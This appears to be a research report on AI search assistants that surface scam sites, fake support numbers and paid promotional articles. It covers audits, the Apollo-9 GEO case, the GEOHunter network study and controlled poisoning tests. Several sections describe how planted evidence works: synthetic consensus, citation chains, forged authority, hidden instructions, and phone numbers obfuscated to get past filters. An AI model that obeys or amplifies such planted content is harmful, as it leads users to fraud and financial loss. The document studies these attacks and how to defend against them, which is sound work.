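Researchers and security companies have also tested live assistants without planting anything. They ask everyday questions, such as where to log in to a bank, and check whether the answers link to sites run by real criminals. These audits measure retrieval, reading and endorsement together, but can't show how many users act on the answers.

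### Questions built from known malicious sites

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, tested ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot, Grok, TextCortex and two Chinese assistants, Doubao and Kimi. They started with about 24,000 addresses from three databases of malicious sites, kept the usable ones that were still online, and drew a random sample of 100. GPT-4o picked five keywords from each page's title, headings and description, then turned them into a question. The researchers gave every assistant both the keywords and the question.

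They classed each answer by its most dangerous link. The worst answers cited a malicious site without a warning. Less dangerous ones cited one with a warning or included it only in the longer source list, which users have to open. A malicious link appeared somewhere in 47% of answers, and 34% cited one in the text.

With the keyword version, Grok cited a malicious site without a warning in 41 of 100 answers, TextCortex in 34 and Kimi in 32. An assistant can retrieve many malicious links and still keep most of them out of its answers. ChatGPT retrieved more than most, about three per query, but cited only 13.2% of them, while Perplexity Pro cited 70.7% of those it retrieved.

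Full questions were safer than keywords for most assistants. ChatGPT gave 60 out of 100 answers with no malicious links when asked full questions, up from 39 with keywords. However, Doubao and Kimi cited malicious sites without a warning more often when asked full questions, apparently because they refused bare keywords such as "gambling" but answered the same request phrased as a question.

The results were much worse when the researchers entered a link's address as the query. Grok had previously left 49 malicious addresses that it could still open in its source list, and it now included 48 of them in the answer itself. Most assistants opened the page and summarised it. The researchers didn't ask whether the address was safe, and asking might have led to more warnings.

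The questions behind the 47% figure came from the malicious pages' own words, which made those pages unusually good matches, so the figure does not measure the risk of an everyday search. However, the researchers removed pages that criminals had placed on otherwise harmless domains, which excludes hacked university sites and probably lure pages on free subdomains, such as FreeDrain's.

The same study found the assistants safer than traditional search. On another 40 queries, Google and Bing each returned malicious links more often than any of the seven assistants. But the researchers had already reported the malicious addresses they found to the assistants' providers, which had begun to act on them. The study also counted every query that returned at least one malicious link, which favours the assistants because their answers contain fewer links. The team checked 1,453 links from the two search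 engines and 1,422 from all seven assistants, or roughly 18 per results page and five per answer.

The comparison is still some evidence that assistants leave out bad results that a search engine would show. It doesn't show how much of the difference comes from better judgement and how much from giving fewer links.

### Login pages and online shops

The models in Netcraft's 2025 test of login addresses couldn't search the web. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) describes a June 2026 test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which could search. The questions were about login pages for several of the world's largest banks and retail brands, with wording such as "How do I access my {brand} account online?"

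Netcraft found malicious links in 1.7% of the assistants' 2,905 answers, or about 49. Of the 20,706 links in those answers, 0.28% were malicious, or about 58. The rate per answer is about six times the rate per link because the average answer contained about seven links. The rate per answer is more useful to a user, though the danger also depends on where the link appears. In one Copilot answer, the first link led to a fake Wells Fargo login page.

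In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, put the same shopping questions about 151 brands to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity and collected 6,795 answers in two rounds. The questions included what the top websites are for buying a brand and whether the brand ships internationally, according to Landymore (2026) in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

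Podqi's broad definition of "risky" covers shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned domains that a fraudster could later take over (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*). Podqi counted every mention of such a site, even if the assistant warned against it.

About 9% of all answers mentioned a risky site. Of these, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned the user away, so about 5% of all answers endorsed a risky site. ChatGPT gave warnings most often, in 24% of its answers that contained a risky site. Perplexity, by contrast, called an unrelated site the official Stüssy store and guaranteed that its goods were authentic.

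The overall rate fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second, although both took place in the same month. The assistants may have improved, or the search results may have changed. If Podqi divided its questions evenly, each assistant gave 15 answers per brand, so one fake shop could appear in many of them. That makes the results less certain than the total of 6,795 suggests.

### Why the rates differ

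| Audit | Questions | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Keywords and questions built from 100 malicious sites | Malicious links, including those only in the source list | 47% of answers |
| Netcraft, 2025 | Where to log in to 50 brands, without web search | Domains the brand didn't own | 34% of domains |
| Netcraft, 2026 | How to reach large brands' login pages | Malicious links | 1.7% of answers |
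| Podqi, 2026 | Where to buy 151 brands | Fake shops, suspected counterfeit sellers and abandoned domains | 9% of answers |

These rates can't show whether assistants became safer between 2025 and 2026. The first audit started with malicious sites and used questions written to match them, while the others started with brands. A question about a bank's login page has one correct answer, but a question about where to buy shoes gives the assistant reason to look beyond the brand's own site. Podqi would also count an abandoned domain, whereas Netcraft's 2026 test counted only sites that attackers already controlled.

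Comparing assistants within a single audit is safer, because they all received the same questions. Perplexity gave malicious results most often in Netcraft's 2026 test and risky ones most often in Podqi's. In the study by Luo and colleagues, its paid version cited the highest proportion of the malicious links it had retrieved. Three separate tests point to a weakness in how Perplexity selects sources, though it may have changed since then.

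The auditors' interests also deserve some weight. Netcraft sells phishing detection and removal, and Podqi sells brand protection, so both have a reason to publicise the problem. Luo and colleagues work at universities, but they were presenting their own tool for checking links.

### Planted phone numbers

A fake phone number is harder for users to check than a suspicious web address because it has no domain name or registration date, and the person who answers can sound convincing. Fraudsters had planted fake support numbers in ordinary search results for years before such numbers appeared in AI answers.

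By August 2025 there were enough reports of scam phone numbers in Google's AI summaries for an entry in a public record of AI incidents. The entry, OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), describes people who called the numbers, gave sensitive information to impostors and lost money. Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* recounts the case of a man named Rivlin. The person who answered his call knew the correct pickup location and quoted accurate prices. Rivlin gave his credit card details and found fraudulent charges the next morning.

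In December 2025 the AI security company Aurascape described how fraudsters planted such numbers. They put pages and PDFs on hacked government and university sites, and wrote YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews full of airline names and support numbers. Much of the text used a question-and-answer format that a model can easily quote. When Aurascape asked an assistant for the official Emirates reservations number, the assistant gave a fraudulent one. A question about booking with British Airways produced the same number.

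Google's AI Overviews also gave several false phone numbers for Emirates, along with booking instructions. In other tests, the assistants gave the correct number but still drew on pages that contained scam numbers, which an audit of the final answers alone would have missed.

Aurascape called this the first real-world campaign of its kind that it knew of. Its announcement gives examples but doesn't include a figure for how often this happens. When Gizmodo asked Perplexity for the Emirates number after the report came out, Perplexity refused to give one, saying that the numbers online conflicted, and sent the user to the airline's website. That was a good answer, but one successful retest of a publicised example doesn't show that Perplexity would handle other airlines equally well.

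Assistants rarely refuse to give a phone number. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing analysis of 178 phone-number queries on seven AI search platforms found that the answer included a number 91% of the time. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* appears to cover the same analysis. The 36% in its title is an error rate, and an incorrect number is not necessarily fraudulent.

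Assistants can also give out wrong numbers without a fraudster being involved. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reports that the two assistants gave a Spanish engineer's number to customers of several pharmacies and shops. He received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months, and investigators had not found the cause. A wrong number is evidence of planting only if it leads to a fraudster or appears on pages that a fraudster published.

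In September 2026 the Israeli researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz described a much larger set of attacks they named Dark Sourcery. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that their system had detected active attacks on 374 brands, mostly airlines, travel platforms and banks. Thousands of new posts appeared every day on government sites, academic sites and social networks. Some contained phone numbers written with unusual characters, which got past filters but could still be read by a model. Removing a post wasn't always enough, because archived copies still supplied the number.

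Fraudsters targeted 374 brands, but that figure doesn't show how many of them an assistant gave a false number for, or how often. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) says only that ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews gave out false numbers in some cases. The call centres at those numbers asked for card details or charged far more than the company's normal fee.

In *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results*, Couch-Friedman (2026) also describes PDFs hidden on hacked sites, including those of museums and charities. One of her readers, Marcia Hannon, needed to change flights for a group of travellers in their 70s and 80s. The Swiss International Air Lines number on their tickets was disconnected and the airline's chat had 47 people waiting, so she called the number Google displayed. The person who answered sent her an authorisation form with the airline's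 logo. She signed it, and an unrelated online marketplace charged her card $4,500. American Express had already flagged the charge as suspicious.

### Cloned shops and an invented contest

The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026. The retailer Next absorbed it, leaving the brand without an official website, and fraudsters put up copies of the site. Landymore reports in *ChatGPT Caught Recommending “Products” That Are Just Scams* that ChatGPT recommended fraudulent sites when someone asked it for popular Russell & Bromley bags.

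Ask Silver, a free service that checks suspected scams, made the discovery. In its warning *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, the British consumer protection body National Trading Standards says the copies took payment for goods that never arrived and received hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations. The visitor figure is one of the few on what users do after an assistant answers, but it doesn't include purchases, and the warning doesn't explain how Ask Silver measured the visits.

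Four of the five sites it lists imitated Russell & Bromley. The fifth seems to have imitated Dunelm, a homeware retailer that had not disappeared. The disappearance of a brand's real site may therefore help a fraudster, but it isn't necessary.

In February 2026, a BBC reporter published a page on his own website that ranked him as the best technology journalist at eating hot dogs, based on a contest he had invented. Netcraft says this single page was enough to make several major AI search tools repeat the claim. Nobody else had written about the contest, so no other page could contradict him.

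The marketing agency Fractl got a similar result with a made-up business, which some models recommended in up to 100% of test runs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026). Luo and colleagues had also built a fictional crypto trading platform whose instructions told programmers to send their private access keys to its server. All eight models they tried through Perplexity copied the harmful code without a warning.

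In another test, they published a site about an invented species and, three weeks later, a second site that posed as the official one and stated that only its own information was reliable. All eight models accepted this claim and warned against the original site, even though it was the better source and they could find it.

### Deliberate poisoning or nothing better to cite

One explanation for such failures is that someone has published material to mislead AI systems. The other is that the assistant has nothing better to cite because it has run into a data void.

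The argument began with propaganda, when NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, drew attention to a Russian network called Pravda. Ynetnews' *From Russia to Iran* presents the network as a case of manipulating language models. Alyukov and colleagues argued in 2025 that data voids better explained why chatbots referred to such material. NPR and NewsGuard later tested popular chatbots and search engines with 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that the chatbots did surprisingly well, so planting a large volume of articles evidently doesn't guarantee success.

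Fraud may be harder for the assistants to handle than false news, because a prominent false story is likely to attract corrections, but fact-checkers are unlikely to investigate whether a small shoe company has a Canadian website.

Podqi's results fit the data-void explanation. Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for smaller ones. The assistants gave risky links in 16% of answers to questions about regional sites and international delivery, topics that many brands never address. They sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none.

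Netcraft also found in 2025 that credit unions and regional banks fared worse than global companies, which it attributed to small companies appearing less often in training data. A shortage of good search results can't explain the difference, because the models in that test weren't searching the web. But the same pattern can have more than one cause. A small brand may also lack the money to get fake sites removed, which would leave more of them for an assistant to find.

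Fraudulent results for large brands are hard to explain by data voids alone. Many genuine pages about Wells Fargo exist, yet assistants put a fake login page first in both of Netcraft's investigations. cloro's *Brand Protection in 2026* reports an audit of 2,400 answers about 40 major consumer brands, in which roughly half the answers for the median brand cited no official source. cloro sells data on AI answers, and unofficial sources can be accurate, but the result suggests that assistants often overlook existing official pages.

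The void can be understood as a lack of good answers to Hannon's specific question. Thousands of pages discuss Swiss International Air Lines, but she needed a working number that would connect her to a person, and the airline had left her without one. A fraudster had deliberately planted a false number, and the lack of a good alternative may explain why it reached her.

The two explanations are therefore compatible, although they suggest different remedies. Removing planted pages helps only until the fraudster publishes more. A company can fill a void by publishing a clear answer, and Next could have done this with a page about what happened to Russell & Bromley. Where no official answer exists, the assistant can decline, as Perplexity did when Gizmodo asked about Emirates.

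The word "poisoning" also causes confusion. National Trading Standards suggests that criminals planted documents in the models' training data, and cites research showing that a small number of documents can compromise a large model. But that research doesn't show what happened here, and ChatGPT could have found the cloned shops through web search. Asking the same question with search switched off would help distinguish these explanations. If the cloned shops still appeared, the model must have learned about them in training or guessed their addresses.

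### Cryptocurrency questions

None of these audits gives a separate rate for cryptocurrency. Luo and colleagues included wallets and exchanges among their 100 topics but reported only combined results. Netcraft's 2026 audit covered banks and retailers, and Podqi's covered shopping.

In November 2024, a developer lost about $2,500 after asking ChatGPT Search for help with code for the Solana blockchain. According to Luo and colleagues, the code sent his private key to a fake Solana service, and thieves took his money within 30 minutes.

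Netcraft later described a campaign that promoted a fake Solana service through tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code repositories. The operators gave their GitHub accounts detailed profiles and plausible histories. At least five people had copied the malicious code into their own public projects. Netcraft thought AI coding tools had helped build some of these projects, but it didn't show that an assistant had suggested the malicious code.

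Judging by the shopping results, the risk is probably highest for new tokens. A token launched an hour ago is close to a data void, with almost no genuine pages about it, whereas an established wallet has plenty, as a well-known brand does. A useful crypto audit would test new tokens and established wallets separately, and check any contract address in the answer as well as the links.

### How the companies responded

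When the Dark Sourcery researchers reported their findings, Google told them that misleading AI answers were outside its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays people who report security flaws. OpenAI closed their report because the results were not reproducible. Globes adds that most of the impersonated companies the researchers contacted said the problem was not theirs to fix because nobody had broken into their systems.

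Google's reply makes some sense as a description of what that program covers, since the fraudsters hadn't hacked its model, but it leaves open which part of the company should handle the report. OpenAI's objection is weaker, because a dangerous answer may appear only occasionally. If an assistant gave a scam number 5% of the time, a tester who asked ten times would have about a 60% chance of never seeing it. The sensible response is to repeat the test many times and measure how often the fault occurs.

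After Podqi's audit, Google and OpenAI said they were continuing to improve accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Antipov reports that Perplexity cited strong results in independent tests and acknowledged that no service is perfectly accurate.

Existing spam filters may give AI answers some protection, since Google's AI features draw on its ordinary search index. In Fudan University research cited by Netcraft, AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional black-hat SEO attacks, but methods designed for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached answers.

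A high filtering rate doesn't mean that the same share of answers is safe. If fraudsters published a million spam pages and the filter missed 0.22% of them, 2,200 would still get through. The fake airline numbers on hacked university and government sites exploit the same weakness in ranking systems as the pharmacy redirects did.

In the replies that Globes reports, the technology companies address whether a false answer counts as a security flaw, not whether they must compensate someone who relied on it. The headline, which says that the companies deny liability, goes further than these replies. For now, victims and their card companies bear most of the cost. Couch-Friedman says that banks sometimes absorb the loss to avoid a long investigation but are becoming less willing to refund these charges.

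## Paid networks that write articles for assistants, 2024–2026

Fraudsters who plant false phone numbers have to get their posts onto sites that assistants read. In China, companies can pay a GEO vendor to write articles about them and publish them on such sites through the vendor's own accounts, usually without disclosing the payment. 环球网's *AI给出的搜索结果,可信吗?*, a Xinhua investigation from January 2026, reports that one vendor charged between 2,980 and 16,980 yuan a year (roughly $400 to $2,400). Most of this trade promotes real products, but researchers have traced its articles from the accounts that post them to the assistants' answers that cite them. Nobody seems to have done this for a fraud campaign.

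### The Apollo-9 wristband

The trade became widely known on 15 March 2026, when China Central Television showed it in its annual consumer-rights broadcast. An industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System and entered details of a fitness wristband he had made up, the Apollo-9. The wristband's features included "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black-hole-level battery life", according to a transcript on the news site 环球网. The program wrote more than ten articles about the Apollo-9, with invented customer feedback and a score that ranked it best in its industry. It then posted two of them to accounts he had prepared.

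Two hours later, the insider asked an assistant about the Apollo-9 wristband. The assistant used an article he had posted that morning, repeating the absurd features and recommending the wristband for older people and health enthusiasts. Within days, two models ranked it highly, according to Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026).

The ranking is the more worrying result because the wristband has to compete with real ones to appear in it. When a question mentions the Apollo-9 by name, there is little competition because few other sources cover it (a data void). Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week*, notes a similar difference in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which assistants mostly ignored the articles on topics other than the invented concept.

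China Media Project (2026) describes the trade as embedding hidden instructions for assistants. The transcript instead describes ordinary articles that make false claims, which a prompt injection filter probably wouldn't have stopped. According to a second transcript on 环球网, one vendor told the programme that the "chain of evidence" has to be complete because a model cross-checks information from several places. The vendor was pitching synthetic consensus, which researchers have also tested in controlled experiments.

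### From two purchased articles to 1,985 accounts

Tang and colleagues wanted to know who publishes such articles and which assistants cite them. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial vendor, because an article they had bought themselves was the only kind they could be certain was paid for. The accounts that published the articles were on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts text, and 360kuai, which belongs to the search company Qihoo 360. From there, a tool called GEOHunter searched for related accounts:

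1. It collects an account's past articles, and a language model picks out the names of clients that the titles promote.
2. It keeps only names that are rare in ordinary writing, because many unconnected people write about famous brands.
3. It searches Bilibili, 360kuai and Baijiahao, Baidu's publishing platform, for other accounts with those names in their titles.
4. It checks these accounts for signs of coordination, then repeats the process with the ones it accepts.

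An account needs to show only one of three signs: it promotes at least two clients, it publishes an article about a client with a title identical or very similar to that of another account's article about the same client, or it posts about a client within a day of at least two other accounts doing so. A single article shows none of these signs and may read like an honest review.

GEOHunter accepted 3,755 accounts. The researchers analysed 1,985 of them, after collecting their articles and excluding genuine news outlets, and counted 466,357 paid placements. This count is an inference, because only 11% of the placements name an identified client in the title. The researchers classified the rest by title format, a text classifier or the account's history. A person who checked 153 articles agreed with 89% of the labels.

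The test of the membership rule is also weak evidence that the rule works, because 65 of the 72 accounts tested belonged to the network. The rule's precision (the share of accepted accounts that belong to the network) and recall (the share of the network's accounts that it accepts) were both 92.3%, but accepting every account would have given a precision of 90.3%. The rule accepted five of the seven ordinary accounts, so some of the 1,985 accounts may not belong to the network. The search also missed accounts, including an estimated third of those it could have reached on Bilibili.

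Posting times are strong evidence that the accounts were coordinated. For each client on Bilibili, the researchers measured how often accounts posted about it in the same week. They then repeated the measurement after shifting each account's posting weeks by a random amount, which kept the account's rhythm but broke any coordination. For the median client, accounts shared 61.5% of their active weeks in the real data and 29.4% in the shifted data. The pattern held for most clients even without the accounts that GEOHunter had accepted only because of same-day posting.

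Articles also moved quickly between platforms. Of the Bilibili placements that reappeared on Baijiahao under the same title, 49% did so within an hour. One title pattern for a top-ten list of anti-wrinkle products appeared 751 times across 215 accounts.

These accounts have few followers. The median on Bilibili was 9, compared with 913 for the few genuine news outlets there. One account with a news-style name had published 915 articles for 44 clients and had 3 followers, yet an assistant cited it in an answer about private hospitals. Among the main Bilibili accounts, 68% published a placement as their first article. An account's registration date can be as misleading as a domain's, since 250 accounts had old registrations but first posted in 2024 or later.

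### Why the network switched to ranked lists

Ranked lists and similar buying guides rose from 16% of placements on the network's core Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025. The core accounts exclude those that mainly publish car makers' press releases. Most of the increase came from new accounts. Among accounts with at least ten placements in both years, the median share rose only from 7% to 10%.

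Lists work well for steering assistants because their titles can closely match users' questions. In *PoisonedRAG*, a planted text had to be retrieved and then lead the model to the attacker's answer, and a list can do both. Its title might be a question about which brand of liver-support tablets is best, while the text ranks the client's brand first. Half of the 2026 list titles repeated the search keyword, and 51% included the year, which makes a page look recent. Of the network's lists that assistants cited, 42% named a brand again in the last paragraph, compared with 16% of unconnected lists.

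The switch happened while Chinese assistants were adding web search, but that doesn't prove vendors were writing for assistants. A list that matches a question can also rank well in an ordinary search engine, and fewer than 1% of the network's 2026 titles mentioned an AI assistant.

### How many cited pages came from the network

For the other half of the study, a tool called GEOProbe put shopping questions to nine assistants in October 2026 and traced the pages they cited. The main test used nine questions on topics that the network targets, such as the best road-bike brands, and asked each one up to three times. The assistants cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve. How many of these came from the network depends on the rule for attributing them:

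| Rule | What counts | All nine assistants | Baidu's Wenxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | The author is a known network account | 4.5% | 18% |
| Extended | Also pages whose title matches a network article for the same client, or whose byline names a network account | 7.2% | 22% |
| Broad | Also any page that names the client | 20% | 38% |

The strict rule misses copies on other websites, and the broad rule counts genuine journalism about the client, so the true share for these questions is probably between the two results. It would be lower for questions in general, because the researchers chose topics on which the network was active.

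About 60 of the roughly 71 pages by known network accounts that make up the strict figure appeared in Wenxin's answers, mainly because Wenxin drew 27% of its citations from Baijiahao. Baidu runs both Wenxin and Baijiahao, so it could act on both. Most other assistants reached the network's articles through copies on news portals and similar sites, and removing the original article or account may not affect those copies.

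The researchers tested ChatGPT and Gemini through APIs, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models are old, so the results may not apply to the current apps. The researchers did not test ByteDance's Doubao, a widely used Chinese assistant, because it blocks access from outside mainland China.

### Whether the articles change the answer

A second test covered 14 clients with long-running campaigns. The researchers asked eight assistants one question about each client's product category and compared how often the answers named the client and a leading brand outside the network. Of the 334 answers, 52% named the client and 68% named the leader. With only 14 questions, the difference could be due to chance.

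The test had no comparison group of similar brands that had bought no articles, so it can't show how much the network contributed to clients appearing in 52% of answers. Some clients also had independent coverage. Assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited a page mentioning it, against 15% of other answers, but this is only an association, and the cited page might be genuine coverage rather than a bought article.

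The number of articles about a client had no clear relation to how often assistants named it, among these 14 clients or in a separate test of 40 others. The client's category mattered much more. Assistants named the client in at least 79% of answers in five categories, such as exam preparation, but in at most 17% in four others, such as cat food. The researchers couldn't explain the difference.

Customers may still believe that the service works. 北京青年报's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), a newspaper investigation from June, reports that vendors show results by asking an assistant the same question before and after a campaign. If the brand now appears, they treat the basic job as done. In the test by Tang and colleagues, three runs of the same question gave inconsistent results in 29% of cases, with some answers naming the client and others not. A vendor could therefore get a convincing before-and-after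 result by luck.

The network also mostly failed to hide a stock-advisory company's regulatory penalty. When asked whether the company was reliable, the assistants mentioned the penalty in 19 of 25 answers, although 20% of the answers cited a network article defending the company. But when they were asked to recommend a GEO vendor, 21 of 25 answers named one that the network promoted.

### Why checking the citations isn't enough

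One way to check an AI answer is to open each cited page and see whether it supports the claim. This catches invented claims and misread sources, but it can't catch a planted article, because the article does make the claim and an answer that reports it accurately will pass.

One client was a bicycle maker that the network called the "king" in a supposedly traditional ranking of "one king and four queens". Between June 2024 and September 2026, 188 accounts published 1,185 placements naming the company. Wenxin repeated the ranking in two of its three answers about road bikes. One of those two answers cited a network article and a page on another website that shared a 2,630-character passage with the article. Every citation would have passed the check, and a reader might have counted the same text as two sources.

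Google's AI Overviews answered the same question better, naming an established rival as the king and attributing the client's title to commercial promotion. To reach that answer, an assistant has to check who is behind a claim as well as whether a page contains it. Tang and colleagues recommend treating linked pages as one source and considering the history of the account that posted them. Other researchers have since built and tested methods for discounting linked sources.

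### What the regulators did, and how the titles changed

Much of this trade was already illegal in China. The Advertising Law requires advertising to be identifiable, and a 2024 enforcement guide applies that rule to unlabelled promotional content online, so even an accurate article can break the law if it isn't labelled. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi (2026), in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, argue that regulators can also punish an invented ranking or score as false advertising without proving that an assistant cited it. They consider cases harder when each article is true but the selection misleads, or when regulators must show that the articles changed an assistant's answers. Because a single answer proves little, they suggest combining repeated tests with records of what the vendor published and when.

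On 30 April 2026, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, began a four-month campaign against abuses of AI. The launch notice, available in English as GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, lists malicious GEO marketing as a form of AI data poisoning. In the notice, the regulator also criticises AI services that don't cross-check their sources or don't mark the links, which puts some responsibility on the assistants.

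By July, the authorities had acted against more than 26,000 accounts and 14,000 AI products, according to 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Those totals cover problems ranging from unregistered models to missing AI labels, and the bulletin has no separate count of cases involving GEO.

The number of core Bilibili accounts publishing placements each month didn't fall after the broadcast, but the titles changed. Ranked lists fell from 50% of placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. The broadcast had used ranked lists as its main example, so vendors may have moved away from them to avoid attention. But part of the fall may have come before the broadcast, and clients may have wanted something different.

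The bicycle maker's campaign kept using rankings until the end of August. In the first days of September, 71 of its 80 placements took other forms. Many were supposed corrections, which warned readers that rankings or AI answers were misleading and then gave the client's "real" position. Most of the accounts that posted them had posted rankings for the same client in August.

Tang and colleagues note that this coincided with the regulator's second bulletin, 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). They say the bulletin named GEO marketing as data poisoning, but that wording comes from the April notice, and the bulletin doesn't mention GEO. Its closest case involves software that runs accounts automatically and fills them with near-identical text. That makes the bulletin a less likely explanation for the sudden change.

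The June newspaper investigation found that vendors had also changed their language, selling "source management" instead of offering to influence a model's answers. China has voluntary GEO standards covering measurement, contracts, pricing and manipulation, according to Pentzek (2026) in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*. In October 2026, the AI company DeepSeek said its new search service would filter out GEO manipulation. But announcing a filter doesn't mean that it can recognise every attempt, as 寻空 (2026) points out in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信*.

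### How much of this applies to fraud

Of the placements for lesser-known clients, 96% promoted ordinary goods and services, such as bicycles, face masks and exam courses. An unlabelled advertisement is deceptive, but it doesn't make the product fraudulent, so the study doesn't measure how often assistants recommend fraudulent products. Financial services made up 14% of these placements, and at least one client was in cryptocurrency, but the study reports no separate results for it.

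This method of distribution could work for fraud because it doesn't require a real product. The vendor in the study published articles about a company that didn't exist, so a fraudster might be able to hire such a vendor as easily as a legitimate business can. Fraudsters already use the same kind of platform. During their search, Tang and colleagues found 335 accounts whose titles mostly advertised fake after-sales hotlines. They excluded these accounts as a separate operation and didn't report whether assistants cited them.

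Some of the reassuring results probably don't apply to new frauds. The assistants could warn about the stock adviser because a regulator had already penalised it, but a newly launched token has no such record. A fraudster also needs much less time than an ordinary client. The Apollo-9 articles reached an assistant in two hours. Among clients with at least fifty placements, the longest campaign lasted a median of 196 days, which gives a platform months to notice a pattern.

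The signs used to detect coordination would also need adjusting for fraudsters. A vendor's accounts can be identified partly because they promote several unrelated clients, whereas a fraudster may have only one fake wallet to promote. Copied titles and bursts of posts on the same day should still help, unless the fraudster uses few accounts and words each article differently. A platform can look for these patterns across all its accounts, but an assistant that retrieves only two or three of the articles may miss them.

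## Controlled tests of planted evidence, 2025–2026

An assistant retrieves only a few pages for most questions, so its answer depends heavily on how the model handles any that are planted. To test this, researchers give a model real search results, add or alter a few pages, and check whether the model recommends something that doesn't exist. Most of these tests assume that the assistant would retrieve the planted pages.

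In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran an early large test of this kind on 17 models. They used language models to write 300 cases covering misinformation, advertising, biased advice, harmful advice and prompt injection. Each case paired a harmless question with one unreliable page, which they added after the genuine search results.

GPT-4.1-mini gave the unsafe answer in 90.5% of runs when the system searched for the user's exact words and gave it the results. The rate was 77.8% when the model could run up to three searches of its own, and 57.4% in a deep research set-up, which splits a question into several searches and reviews the findings. The safest combination was Claude Sonnet 4.5 running its own searches, with unsafe answers in 4.6% of runs. These rates are high partly because the researchers kept a case only if its planted page had already fooled a small model, Qwen3-8B.

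GPT-4.1-mini failed less often when it searched more, but it rarely searched enough on its own. When it could choose how many searches to run, it failed about 74% of the time whether the limit was three or nine. When it had to use every search, the failure rate fell to 50% with three searches and 37% with nine. The planted page appeared only in the first set of results, so each later search added more genuine pages. A fraudster with pages on related questions could remove the benefit of extra searching.

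Users would have been unlikely to notice the damage. When the models ran their own searches, another model rated how useful the answers seemed, and the average was 92.2 out of 100 with the planted page and 91.4 without it.

Dong and colleagues also looked at 8,933 top-ranked ordinary search results and found that 380 (4.3%) came from content farms or similar low-quality sites. Letting an agent search the web changed its yes-or-no answer to 46 of 1,000 health questions, often towards accepting an unproven treatment.

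### Which kinds of planted evidence work

Chen and colleagues put 44 questions to each of 13 models, once with clean results and once under each of six attacks, for 308 cases per model. The attack success rates use only the 264 attack cases. Every attack promoted an invented product, service or strategy. The model that judged the answers counted a recommendation even if it came with a caveat such as "consult a professional".

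| Attack | What the model receives | Average of 13 models | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Commands in invisible parts of one page | 0.3% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Hidden pseudo-facts | Invented evidence in the same places | 2.4% | 0.0% | 18.2% |
| Misleading snippet | The claim appears only in the search summary | 1.2% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Forged authority | One page that appears to come from an expert or institution | 14.2% | 22.7% | 27.3% |
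| Synthetic consensus | Three kinds of source agree without citing one another | 24.8% | 34.1% | 72.7% |
| Citation chain | An authority page, a review that cites it, and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% | 61.4% | 65.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's target, and GPT-5.4-mini did so twice in 264 cases. Gemini 3 Flash did so 83 times, or 31.4%. Gemini's overall rate is much lower than its 73% for synthetic consensus because it gives equal weight to three attacks that seldom worked on any model.

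The models that did well seem to have succeeded in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that the planted pages looked coordinated and based its answers on other pages. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per case on average, which suggests it relied more on what it had learned in training. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched 4.9 times per case, more than any other model, and still failed in 9.1% of attacks.

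Chen and colleagues then varied the number of planted sources on Gemini 3 Flash. Synthetic consensus succeeded in 39% of cases with one source, 55% with two and 77% with three, whereas repeating one page made little difference. The planted pages' position also mattered little. With three agreeing sources, the success rate was 77% at the top of the results, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom. With about 44 cases in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

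Averaged over all the models, the citation chain worked in 66% of cases on consumer technology questions but only 18% on finance questions. The technology questions included password managers and encrypted storage, which are probably the closest match to a crypto wallet.

An attack can also influence an answer without producing a recommendation. A judge scored each answer from 0 (matched a reference answer) to 1 (fully adopted the attacker's claim). Among the citation-chain attacks that failed, 15% still moved the score by at least 0.3 compared with the same model's answer to clean results. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6's score shifted by that much in eight of its 264 cases.

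### How few pages are enough

Luo and Chen made a smaller change to the evidence. They took genuine pages about 225 kinds of product and replaced only the most prominent brand name with an invented one. The models had to answer from ten fixed pages and couldn't search again. An answer failed if it included the invented name, and in 99% of failures the name was in the list of recommendations.

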